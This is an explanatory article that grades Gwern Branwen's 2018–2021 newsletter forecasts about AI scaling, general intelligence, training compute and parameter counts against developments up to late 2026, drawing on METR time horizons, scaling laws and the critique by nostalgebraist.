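# Gwern's annual newsletter reviews of AI progress, 2018–2021, and how their expectations turned out

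## What did Gwern's annual reviews say about AI, and what in them can be graded?

Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous researcher and writer who publishes long essays on AI, psychology and statistics on his website, gwern.net. He is best known for arguing early that language models would keep improving as they grew. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recorded in August 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as one of the first people to see this coming. The year-end issues of his newsletter are one way to check that reputation, because in them he assessed the state of AI for general readers before the outcome was known.

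Gwern's newsletter is a monthly mailing of links, short reviews and notes on changes to his site. According to the site's *Changelog*, it moved to Substack in May 2020, after reaching its previous host's limit of 5,000 subscribers. He has also written an annual review for each year since at least 2015, a summary issue with a title such as "2018 News". It lists his own writing, the best links by subject, and the books, films and anime he liked. Under the heading "Overview", he then discusses the year in AI, genetics, virtual reality, Bitcoin and sometimes politics. He wrote a long essay on AI in the 2018 overview and a single dense paragraph on it in the 2019 one.

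### The basic ideas

Most of the AI systems that Branwen discussed are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers gradually so that the network gives better answers. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a network's size, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Scaling means making a network larger and training it on more data with more computation. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent if developers train them at sufficient scale on varied enough data. This is much stronger than the claim that scaling improves results, so evidence for the weaker claim is not automatically evidence for the hypothesis.

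Two language models from OpenAI changed his mind. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many. Both learned mainly through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. At this stage the model isn't explicitly trained to translate or summarize. Yet when a user typed a few worked examples of a task into GPT-3's prompt, it could often continue with new cases, even though its parameters did not change. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. In the interview with Patel, Branwen recalled GPT-3 as the crucial test because, if scaling were bogus, such a large increase in size should have produced nothing important.

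In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. The method's best-known results in 2018 were in games, which take up a good part of that year's review.

### The reviews, year by year

Branwen wrote in *2018 News* that 2018 resembled 2017 "but more so": deep learning (large, many-layered neural networks) had come to dominate language processing, and reinforcement learning had moved on from the board game Go to the far messier video game Dota 2. Branwen considered self-driving cars the year's biggest disappointment.

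Gwern's summaries need checking even when they describe the past. He credited OpenAI's Dota system with "human-level" play, while his own list of links for the year records amateur human level at one stage and, later, two losses in two games at the 2018 championship. Both descriptions can be true because "human-level" covers everything from a casual player to a professional, and several of his expectations are vague in the same way.

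In the 2018 overview, Branwen also considered which abilities machines acquire first. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that chess is easy for computers while seeing and walking are hard, the reverse of what people find. Branwen thought that deep learning was ending the paradox. He cited a rule of thumb, which he tentatively attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that deep learning could by then do anything that takes a human less than a second of thought. Older symbolic programs, which search through explicit options by fixed rules, already beat people at some tasks that need much longer thought. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, combined the two approaches, using a network to judge positions instantly and a tree search to look ahead. Branwen expected the range of under-one-second tasks to expand gradually as networks grew. He gave a direction and a cause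 for this change, but no rate beyond "gradually".

*2019 News* gives a shorter and more confident verdict. Gwern called scaling "the theme of 2019" and wrote that language models, image generators and game-playing agents had all benefited from more computation and data, well past the point where critics had said size alone would stop helping. He drew a thesis from this about how general intelligence could arise, and he was again disappointed with self-driving cars.

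In the same overview, he gave a timescale for virtual reality but none for his thesis about general intelligence, a far larger claim. After a good but unspectacular launch year for the Oculus Quest headset, he expected virtual reality to be adopted slowly over several decades, as personal computers were. The overview's subtitle also lists a discussion of the 2010s and an intellectual autobiography, but neither is on the page now. *2020 Review Article*, a survey of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, mentions a piece by him on his own and the world's progress from 2010 to 2019, which may be the missing part.

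*2020 News*, the review for the year of GPT-3, still had nothing under its "Overview" heading in May 2026. Gwern's judgement of 2020 has to be found instead in the first item on his list of the year's writings, "GPT-3 implications & the scaling hypothesis". He began it as commentary in the May 2020 monthly issue and expanded it into the essay "The Scaling Hypothesis", which contains his forecasts about larger models. He left other issues unfinished too, so the blank overview is not a sign that he had changed his mind or lost interest. *2024 News* is a template with "TODO" where the writings should be, and the subtitle of *January 2026 News* (2026) still contains "links on TODO".

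The text of the 2021 page, "2021 News", could not be consulted, so the gradable material comes from two overviews and one essay.

### The dating problem

A forecast earns credit only if its author made it before the event, and on gwern.net the date in a title is weak evidence of that. *About This Website* describes the site's ideal as long-term essays "which improve over time". In *Gwern’s 2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, Branwen said he prefers wikis to blogs and described publishing as just another edit. He also stopped tracking each edit separately and began to batch them, according to *Design graveyard*. These practices are reasonable for a reference site, but they make it harder to find out what he thought in December 2018.

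*November 2021 News* (2021) is the clearest case of an issue that contains material later than its date. It links to image generators from 2022 and one paper from 2023, and it includes a comment about whether another model is the best free one "as of March 2022?". A reader who dated everything in the issue to November 2021 would credit Branwen with knowing about systems that did not yet exist.

The two main reviews show slighter traces of later editing. In *2018 News* he complained that DeepMind had made little progress on the strategy game StarCraft II, then added that "it turned out I just needed more patience". DeepMind showed its StarCraft system, AlphaStar, in January 2019, so he must have written the aside after 2018 ended, though it could have been weeks or years later. The review also lists a genetics paper under 2020, perhaps because he or a script updated the reference when a journal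 published it. In *2019 News*, a small counter beside a 1994 essay reads "32ya", meaning thirty-two years ago, which is correct only in 2026. A script updates the counter without changing the opinions in the review.

Other date stamps help little. The site's *‘newsletter/2020’ directory* dates every 2020 issue to 2019, including the one that discusses GPT-3, possibly because Gwern created the blank pages in advance. *January 2020 News* (2020) links back to a "2019 round-up", which suggests that the review existed early in 2020, but he could have edited that page too.

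Emailed copies would settle the matter, since they can't be revised after they arrive. But the Substack archive starts with the April 2020 issue, too late for either overview, and the mailings from then until December 2020 are little more than pointers to the website. Branwen wrote in *Gwern.net Newsletter* that he sent the pointer of 6 June 2020 because of "extensive editing & expansion of the GPT-3 discussion". So his most important forecasts were already changing within days of being published. No annual review went out between the December 2020 and January 2021 mailings. His last changelog on LessWrong, *Recent updates to (2017–2019)*, is an index of writings that refers readers to the newsletter for anything later.

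The mailing for May 2021, the last in the Substack archive, gives some reassurance because it is dated and contains the whole issue. It went out on 11 June 2021. In it, Branwen speculated that intelligence consists of small programs, that very large networks are the best way to find them, and that great numbers of similar neurons could do the work. This is close to the thesis of the 2019 review. Even on the most suspicious reading, he held something like that view by June 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT made large language models famous.

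The StarCraft aside also counts slightly in his favour, because he left the mistaken complaint in place and put the correction next to it when he could have deleted both. He may still have made other corrections silently. It is sensible to treat the 2018 and 2019 wording as probably original, to give no credit for any phrase that reflects knowledge of later events, and to give more weight to claims that a dated source supports.

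### How the grading works

An expectation, for this purpose, is any statement about what would happen later, with or without a date or a probability. Verdicts on the year just past do not count, and neither do complaints about critics. Each expectation then faces a check on three points, against the state of the world in December 2026:

- Direction: did things move the way he expected?
- Size: was the change about as large as he expected?
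- Timing: did it come when he expected?

Each expectation gets one of five grades. It is "right" if the direction was correct and any size or timing he gave was not seriously off. It is "partly right" if the direction was correct but the size or timing was badly off, or if only part of it came true. It is "wrong" if the direction was mistaken, "still open" if its time has not run out, and "too vague to grade" if no plausible event could have counted against it. Many of the expectations have no size or date. That is not an error in itself, but a "right" for one of them means only that he got the direction right, which is much easier than also getting the size or timing right.

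A remark from *2018 News* shows how the grading works. Branwen was impressed by robots that learn through trial and error, but said he did not know how many manual workers they would displace, because "even if software is solved, the robotic hardware is still expensive!" Read literally, the remark describes prices in 2018, but it implies that hardware costs would slow the replacement of workers even after the software became good enough. Its grade is "too vague" because it gives a direction without a size or timing. Branwen named neither a price nor a number of jobs, and although "still" hints that prices would fall, he did not say how fast. The price of robots in 2026 therefore could not refute the remark and would do little to confirm it.

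A small change would have made the claim gradable. Had he written that a robot able to stock shelves would cost more than a shop worker's annual pay until at least 2025, we could check that against a price list. A few lines later he made a more gradable claim: there would be many blue-collar jobs "for a long time to come", but they would get worse. Employment and wage figures are relevant to that, though eight years may not count as a long time.

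Branwen had dated forecasts he could have used as models. In the interview, he recalled that the AI researcher Shane Legg had predicted a first generalist system around 2019, roughly human-like agents around 2025 and artificial general intelligence by 2030. People can dispute what qualifies as a "generalist system", but the dates make it possible to check whether the predictions came true on time.

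The lack of probabilities also prevents anyone from testing Branwen's calibration, which is the match between a forecaster's confidence and how often the forecasts come true. Suppose that seven of ten expectations in the reviews prove correct. Branwen was well calibrated if he gave each a 70% chance and badly overconfident if he gave each 95%, and his wording is consistent with both. The standard measure for a single forecast, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast that fails scores 0.95², or about 0.90, if it was given a 95% chance, but only about 0.30 if it was given 55%, and "I expect" could mean either probability.

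A simple percentage of correct expectations would also mean little, because it depends on how one divides up Gwern's sentences. His 2019 thesis about general intelligence makes at least half a dozen claims in one sentence, and a grader could count it as one success, as six, or as a mix of successes and failures.

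## Was he right about how AI would become general?

Branwen began his argument in *2018 News* with perception. Older AI programs could manipulate symbols, but nobody had a reliable way to turn a photo of a cat into the symbol CAT for them to use. He thought neural networks had solved this by converting messy data into embeddings, lists of numbers that capture what an image or a word has in common with others. He therefore saw a "pincer movement" on human abilities, in which networks handled tasks that need less than a second of thought, symbolic programs handled some of the much longer ones, and hybrids such as AlphaGo handled some of those in between.

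### The one-second rule

The rule probably comes from Andrew Ng, not LeCun. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in November 2016 that AI could probably automate, then or soon after, any mental task that takes an ordinary person less than a second. LeCun may have said something similar, but the difference in wording matters more than the attribution. Branwen's version omits Ng's "probably" and describes deep learning as already able to do any such task.

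METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since measured something close to this limit. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, human experts are first timed on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each model's success to the human time. If *t* is the time a human needs and *h* is the model's "time horizon", the fitted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. Because the horizon is measured in human time, it suits a rule about seconds of human thought. It isn't a clean cut-off, though, since GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied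 on the rest.

*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a summary of METR's first paper on the subject, gives GPT-2, released early in 2019, a horizon of two seconds. This means it failed half the time at tasks that take a person two seconds, which suggests that "anything" was too strong in 2018, at least outside vision. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published the newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is down to about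 3.6 months. An increase from two seconds to forty hours is a factor of 72,000, or about sixteen doublings, in under eight years.

Specialists with much better data than Branwen had in 2018 also found the pace hard to predict. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, and an 80th percentile of around 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that by early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and her forecast felt "much too conservative". The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

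These numbers are less certain than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Both corrections are far too small to cancel sixteen doublings.

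The tasks may also be tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data on work done inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, which Faisal gives as nine minutes. This gap is a serious objection to forecasts that extrapolate METR's curve. But nine minutes is more than 500 times as long as one second, and 80% is a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%.

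Branwen was right that the one-second limit would "gradually expand." It has risen steadily, but few readers would have expected so steep a rise from the word "gradually."

He attributed the expansion to bigger networks and to better training methods, architectures and data. Better training turned out to matter a great deal, as reasoning models show. These are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to train them to do it well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it built one, DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, it trained a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, on mathematics and programming problems, with simple programs rewarding correct final answers and use of a set format. The model went from solving about 16% of problems from a hard American mathematics competition at the first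 attempt to solving over 70%. Its chains of working also grew longer, although nobody had set their length.

So part of the expansion came from stringing quick steps together. Each pass through the network still resembles a snap judgement, but the model can make thousands of them, each using the earlier working as input. DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo-style tree search but reported that it could not get it to work well for this purpose. Of the two sides in the pincer movement, the neural side made most of the progress. Branwen's remark that hybrids "sometimes" crack a problem is too vague to grade, because a single example would make it true.

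### The strong connectionist thesis

Connectionism is the view that intelligence arises from many simple connected units, without explicit rules. In *2019 News*, Branwen wrote that a strong form of it looked more correct every year. His evidence was GPT-2, the image generator StyleGAN, DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaStar and MuZero, and the popularity of "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods able to use more computation, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

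This evidence was good evidence that scaling helps within a domain, but weak evidence for the thesis that it leads to general intelligence. StyleGAN only generated images. AlphaStar played one game and was first trained to imitate human players. MuZero learned several games without being given their rules, but it planned its moves with a hand-written tree search. Only GPT-2 attempted a wide range of tasks, and it did most of them badly. Branwen was therefore making a forecast, not just describing a trend.

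The thesis is about how general intelligence "can be reached", which could mean only that this is one possible way to reach it. This section treats it as an expectation about how developers would build the most general systems, and divides it into six claims about method and one about the end result.

| Claim in the 2019 thesis | Grade |
|---|---|
| Very large networks of simple units | Right |
| End-to-end training on varied multimodal tasks | Partly right |
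| Reasoning without hand-built symbolic modules | Right |
| No completely new kind of hardware | Right |
| Learning "purely from the ultimate reward signals" | Wrong |
| Recursive self-improvement by meta-learning | Partly right |
| The result is general intelligence | Still open |

The claims about simple units and hardware were clearly right. The leading models of 2026 are very large neural networks, and they run on graphics processors and similar chips that descend directly from those of 2019. Developing them did not require quantum or brain-like computers.

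End-to-end training means adjusting a whole network together toward one objective, instead of building its parts separately. Multimodal tasks involve several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. Current models do learn from an enormous variety of material, and many of them handle images. But their abilities came mostly from text, and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason without any images. Developers also train models in separate stages with different objectives, not in the single long process Branwen described.

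His claim about symbolic modules was more controversial in 2019, when many researchers expected neural networks to need a built-in logic engine. When reasoning models appeared, some sceptics said these were no longer just language models. The programmer antirez answered that DeepSeek-R1 is still just a language model, producing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another like its predecessors.

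AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind presented in July 2024, is a harder case. It solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Lean is a hand-built program for symbolic reasoning, so this success of neural reasoning arguably depended on something Branwen had called unnecessary.

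That goes too far, because Lean checks steps and doesn't choose them. It is a tool outside the network, just as it is a tool for a mathematician who uses it. But AlphaProof used Lean throughout its search for each proof, not only to certify finished ones, and trained on the proofs that passed, so its combination of network and search resembles AlphaGo's. Programs that check answers also supplied the rewards that trained DeepSeek-R1. Branwen's claim is right about the network that does the reasoning, but less clearly right about the rest of the system.

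The claim about reward was wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, and the text used in pretraining comes largely from people. Even DeepSeek's purest experiment with reward started from a model that had been trained on trillions of words. The claim could hold if prediction error counted as a kind of reward, but then "purely" and "ultimate" would mean almost nothing. Branwen also wrote in 2020 that the idea of reaching intelligence through pretraining had "never struck me as convincing" before GPT-3, which counts against that reading. So in 2019 he seems to have expected reward to matter much more, and he changed his mind a few months later.

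Sutton drew a different conclusion from the same facts. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he criticized language models for imitating people instead of learning from their own experience. A system that learned everything from reward might still overtake language models, but none had done so by December 2026.

Branwen's sentence about recursive self-improvement describes a network that discovers better ways of learning inside itself during training. Something like this happened when language models began to pick up tasks from examples in a prompt, although how much they learn from those examples is disputed. The term more commonly means AI that speeds up the development of better AI, which has also begun. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study that found AI might be doubling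 the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But the models there help engineers with code and experiments, which is a different mechanism from the one in Branwen's thesis.

### How general the systems are

The best evidence that AI has become general, as the thesis predicted, comes from unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of a new interactive environment by exploring it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

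Models have done less well at ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two at the top of its own index of benchmark results. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal notes that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

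One cause of this unevenness is how developers now train models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can give one instantly for a correct proof or a working program, but not for a promising research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, commenting on METR's update, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. In his thesis, Branwen assumed a wide variety of tasks with reward signals, but he did not explain where those signals would come from when nobody can quickly judge success.

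Whether AI has become general is therefore still an open question. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Models that can do that but can't reliably do a research group's everyday work are general by some definitions and not by others, and Branwen didn't say which definition he meant.

### The objection from nostalgebraist

The blogger nostalgebraist, who ran a language-model bot on Tumblr and had read tens of thousands of model outputs, published a detailed dissent at the time, *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021). The blogger divided the enthusiasts' argument into four steps, named Branwen among its proponents, and accepted the first three steps. These were that more computation and data would keep reducing a model's prediction error, that the improvement might continue until no pattern in human writing was left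 to learn, and that a model that had learned every such pattern would have a large share of human abilities.

The fourth step, which nost disputed, was that each affordable increase in scale adds enough intelligence to matter. The argument would be urgent if general intelligence needed ten times more computation, but irrelevant if it needed a hundred successive tenfold increases. Enthusiasts answered that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2, but nost thought the tests could not establish this. Food at the end of a maze gives a mouse a reason to show what it can do, whereas a language model only continues text, including text by people who make mistakes. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on the task. Either the prompts hid much of GPT-3's ability, or its extra size had added very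 little.

The same objection applied to meta-learning. A few sentence pairs can't teach a model French, so a model given them in a prompt could presumably already translate and used the examples only to identify the task. This is a good reason to discount some early claims about GPT-3, and one reason Branwen's claim about meta-learning is only partly right.

The essay's forecasts did less well. In it, nost wrote that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". This was partly right. The models have been impactful, but they have also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is not banal. It was wrong to expect that models would stay weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and that "little will come of it". It was also wrong to say that they would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. To nost's credit, the essay included corrections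 when it came out. One concerned the claim that abilities improve smoothly with size, because early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, had shown sudden jumps on some tasks.

A reasonable defence of nost is that the forecasts were about larger language models, not models that developers later trained with rewards. When DeepSeek trained a network with rewards, the network solved over four times as many competition problems as before without being any larger. This fits the suspicion that prompting had concealed much of what models could do. In the essay, nost had even allowed that GPT-3 might be "far smarter" than its results conveyed, but made forecasts that assumed it wasn't. Branwen came closer on the outcome, though the reasoning models needed both pretraining, which his 2019 thesis left out, and reward, which nost's forecasts left out.

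### Two remarks from 2021

In the *May 2021 Gwern.net Newsletter*, Gwern (2021) welcomed ByT5, a Google language model that reads text byte by byte, roughly one letter at a time. Most language models read tokens, which hide the spelling of words and make their sounds harder to learn. He wrote that models like ByT5 meant "we'll get our rhyming & pun-making language models yet!" He was partly right, because language models did learn to rhyme and make puns, but they did so while still reading tokens. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that one such model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, selects possible rhyming words before it writes the line that leads to them.

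In *November 2021 News*, Gwern wrote that an agent combining three DeepMind systems "would be of remarkable generality". MuZero learns a model of its environment and plans with it, Perceiver IO handles almost any type of input and output, and Player of Games can play games with hidden information, such as poker. No public system has combined the three, so his expectation remains untested. GPT-6 Astra is general, but it doesn't confirm his expectation because OpenAI started from a language model rather than a game-playing agent.

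## Was he right about how far models would be scaled, and who would do it?

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his 2020 essay on GPT-3, Branwen admitted that he had expected the model to have closer to 100 billion parameters than the actual 175 billion. Earlier models, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had led him to think that the returns to size were starting to shrink, and that going beyond 100 billion might be hard to justify. He had been less doubtful in *2019 News*, where he described scaling as already beating its critics. When GPT-3 continued the trend of the smaller models, he concluded that much larger ones were both possible and worth building.

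### The scaling laws

The trend came from OpenAI. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported on models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured each model's loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better prediction means a lower loss. With plenty of data and computation, the loss depended on the number of parameters *N* as follows:

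*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

Each doubling of *N* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a cut of about 5%. The loss follows the same kind of law for data and training compute, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. On such a curve the loss keeps falling, but each further cut of the same percentage requires multiplying the scale by the same factor again. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually, because the loss cannot fall to zero, but they had seen no sign of it.

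Branwen extended GPT-3's version of the curve, *L* = 2.57 × *C*^−0.048, where *L* is loss and *C* is training compute. The formula gives a loss of 1.73 at GPT-3's compute and 1.24 at a thousand times as much. He thought GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss of 3.3, and asked what a further cut of about 30% would bring.

The comparison mixes two units. Branwen's figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 uses base-2 logarithms, but the scaling laws use natural logarithms. In those units GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so GPT-3 cut the loss by a quarter rather than a half. The correction helps his case, because the next thousandfold increase would bring a slightly larger cut than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 that had impressed him.

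Branwen could not say which abilities would come with the lower loss. He asked what future models would learn and answered, "I don't know." In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that it is possible to test whether error falls as a power of compute, but not whether new abilities will emerge, because nobody states which abilities or when. Their objection applies to Branwen's essay, except for one benchmark that he named.

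### A hundred to a thousand times GPT-3

Branwen expected models to be scaled up by far more than a factor of ten: "You know what's cool? 100–1000×". He didn't say by when. Elsewhere in the essay he applied the same range to compute, so the claim can be checked. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. Scaling that up by 100–1000× gives about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

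The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. Epoch estimates that compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 100 in just under three years and a factor of 1,000 in a little over four. His expectation was right, though the top of his range was too low.

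Developers publish little about their training runs, so these figures are estimates. For some models, Epoch AI had to infer compute from benchmark scores. Those estimates can't be used as evidence that more compute produces better scores, but they are good enough to show that the compute used in training runs grew by a factor in the hundreds.

In a footnote, Branwen also estimated how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as a person does. He assumed that people make about half GPT-3's error and got 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months, someone could do this in 2027. If developers instead waited until it cost about $1 billion, it would take until 2038. He called the extrapolation irresponsible, which is fair, since he had no good measurement of human performance on the same text. A run that size would be about 1,400 times larger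 than Grok 4's, so 2027 looks much too early. At Epoch's growth rate the year would be about 2029, and the forecast can't be graded yet.

### Why parameters became a poor yardstick

Branwen wrote that scaling models to trillions of parameters would be possible and useful, and would cost perhaps $10–100 million in 2020 dollars. This claim is harder to judge than the one about compute, because the best way to use compute changed.

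Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. They estimated that, for a compute budget *C*, the best number of parameters grows as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of data only as *C*^0.27. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

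In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned the earlier advice with *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they used the same amount of compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to train a model a quarter of the size on over four times the data. The smaller model, Chinchilla, beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on most tasks.

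Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used one fixed schedule, having found that the choice of schedule made little difference to fully trained models. But they advised stopping well before training was complete, and a model stopped halfway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule was meant to end there.

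The two rules diverge quickly. The table starts from GPT-3's actual size for the Kaplan rule and uses 20 tokens per parameter for the Chinchilla rule.

| Training compute | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same as GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters, 0.3 trillion tokens | 51 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 5 trillion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 0.5 trillion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |
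| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 27 trillion parameters, 1.9 trillion tokens | 1.6 trillion parameters, 32 trillion tokens |

Someone who correctly predicted a thousandfold increase in compute could therefore be wrong about the number of parameters by a factor of 17. By the Chinchilla rule, GPT-3 itself was more than three times too big for the compute used to train it.

Parameter counts are also misleading because many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Most of the parameters go unused for that token. Google passed a trillion parameters this way within eight months of GPT-3, with the 1.57-trillion-parameter Switch Transformer. In *January 2021 News* (2021), Branwen noted that the approach was starting to show its limits. He had already written in the essay that such parameters were not comparable to those of a "dense"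 model, which uses all of its parameters on every token.

By his own standard, his expectation of trillions of parameters was only partly right. Mixture-of-experts models of that size are common and useful. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. The largest dense model of published size still seems to be Google's PaLM, from 2022, with 540 billion.

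Branwen's cost estimate was more accurate, and it was right for a model of about a trillion parameters. He put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million, so $100 million would have bought twenty times the compute. By the Kaplan rule, that is enough for about nine times the parameters, or 1.6 trillion, which is only the bottom of the "trillions". Ten trillion would have cost over a billion dollars. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That works out to about ten times GPT-3's compute, or $50 million even at 2020 prices.

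Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to put the cost of the most expensive training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Branwen suggested that "human-like performance in many domains" might take 100 times GPT-3 and cost up to a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project, or about $285 million in today's money. He was heavily sarcastic about people who would find that too expensive.

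### WinoGrande and other systems

He named the WinoGrande benchmark, a large set of common-sense problems modelled on the Winograd schema. In a typical schema, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to decide what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Guessing gets half of the problems right, and people get about 94%. GPT-3 reached 77.7% with examples in its prompt. Branwen judged from the graphs that models would solve the test by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters.

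It fell much sooner. In 2022 Google researchers reported 96.1% for ST-MoE-32B, a mixture of experts with 269 billion parameters that they had trained further on the task. That is easier than answering from only a few examples, as the models in his graphs did. Tested that way, GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, well above GPT-3 but below people. His expectation was right, though "by 10 trillion" was a very loose bound. His method was also loose. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a more careful projection from the same GPT-3 results, warned that benchmark scores can't be read directly off the scaling laws, because answering test questions is a different task from predicting the next token.

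Branwen also expected large pretrained models to become vital components of other systems, "plugged into" them to provide a ready-made understanding of language and the world. He was right. Reasoning models and the agents that write software depend on them, and robots use them too. In Google's SayCan, from 2022, a language model rates how useful each possible next step would be for an instruction such as fetching a can of Coke, and a separately trained network estimates whether the robot can carry out that step. SayCan needed the second network because the language model knew nothing about what that robot could do, so Branwen's "immediately" was too strong a word for what pretraining provides.

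He also asked a more ambitious question, which shouldn't count as a forecast. He wondered whether people would soon be discussing a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, trained on 100 times the data, including video and robotics, as the core of an agent that plans like MuZero and learns thousands of tasks at once. In October 2025 he added in brackets, "Roughly, yes." That is generous, because no known model has 100 times GPT-3's parameters and the planning part has not come about. But the data did grow as he imagined. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3. Models also handle several kinds of input, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on many tasks.

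### The arms race

Branwen was much less successful at predicting what people would do. He wrote that few organisations were likely to change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

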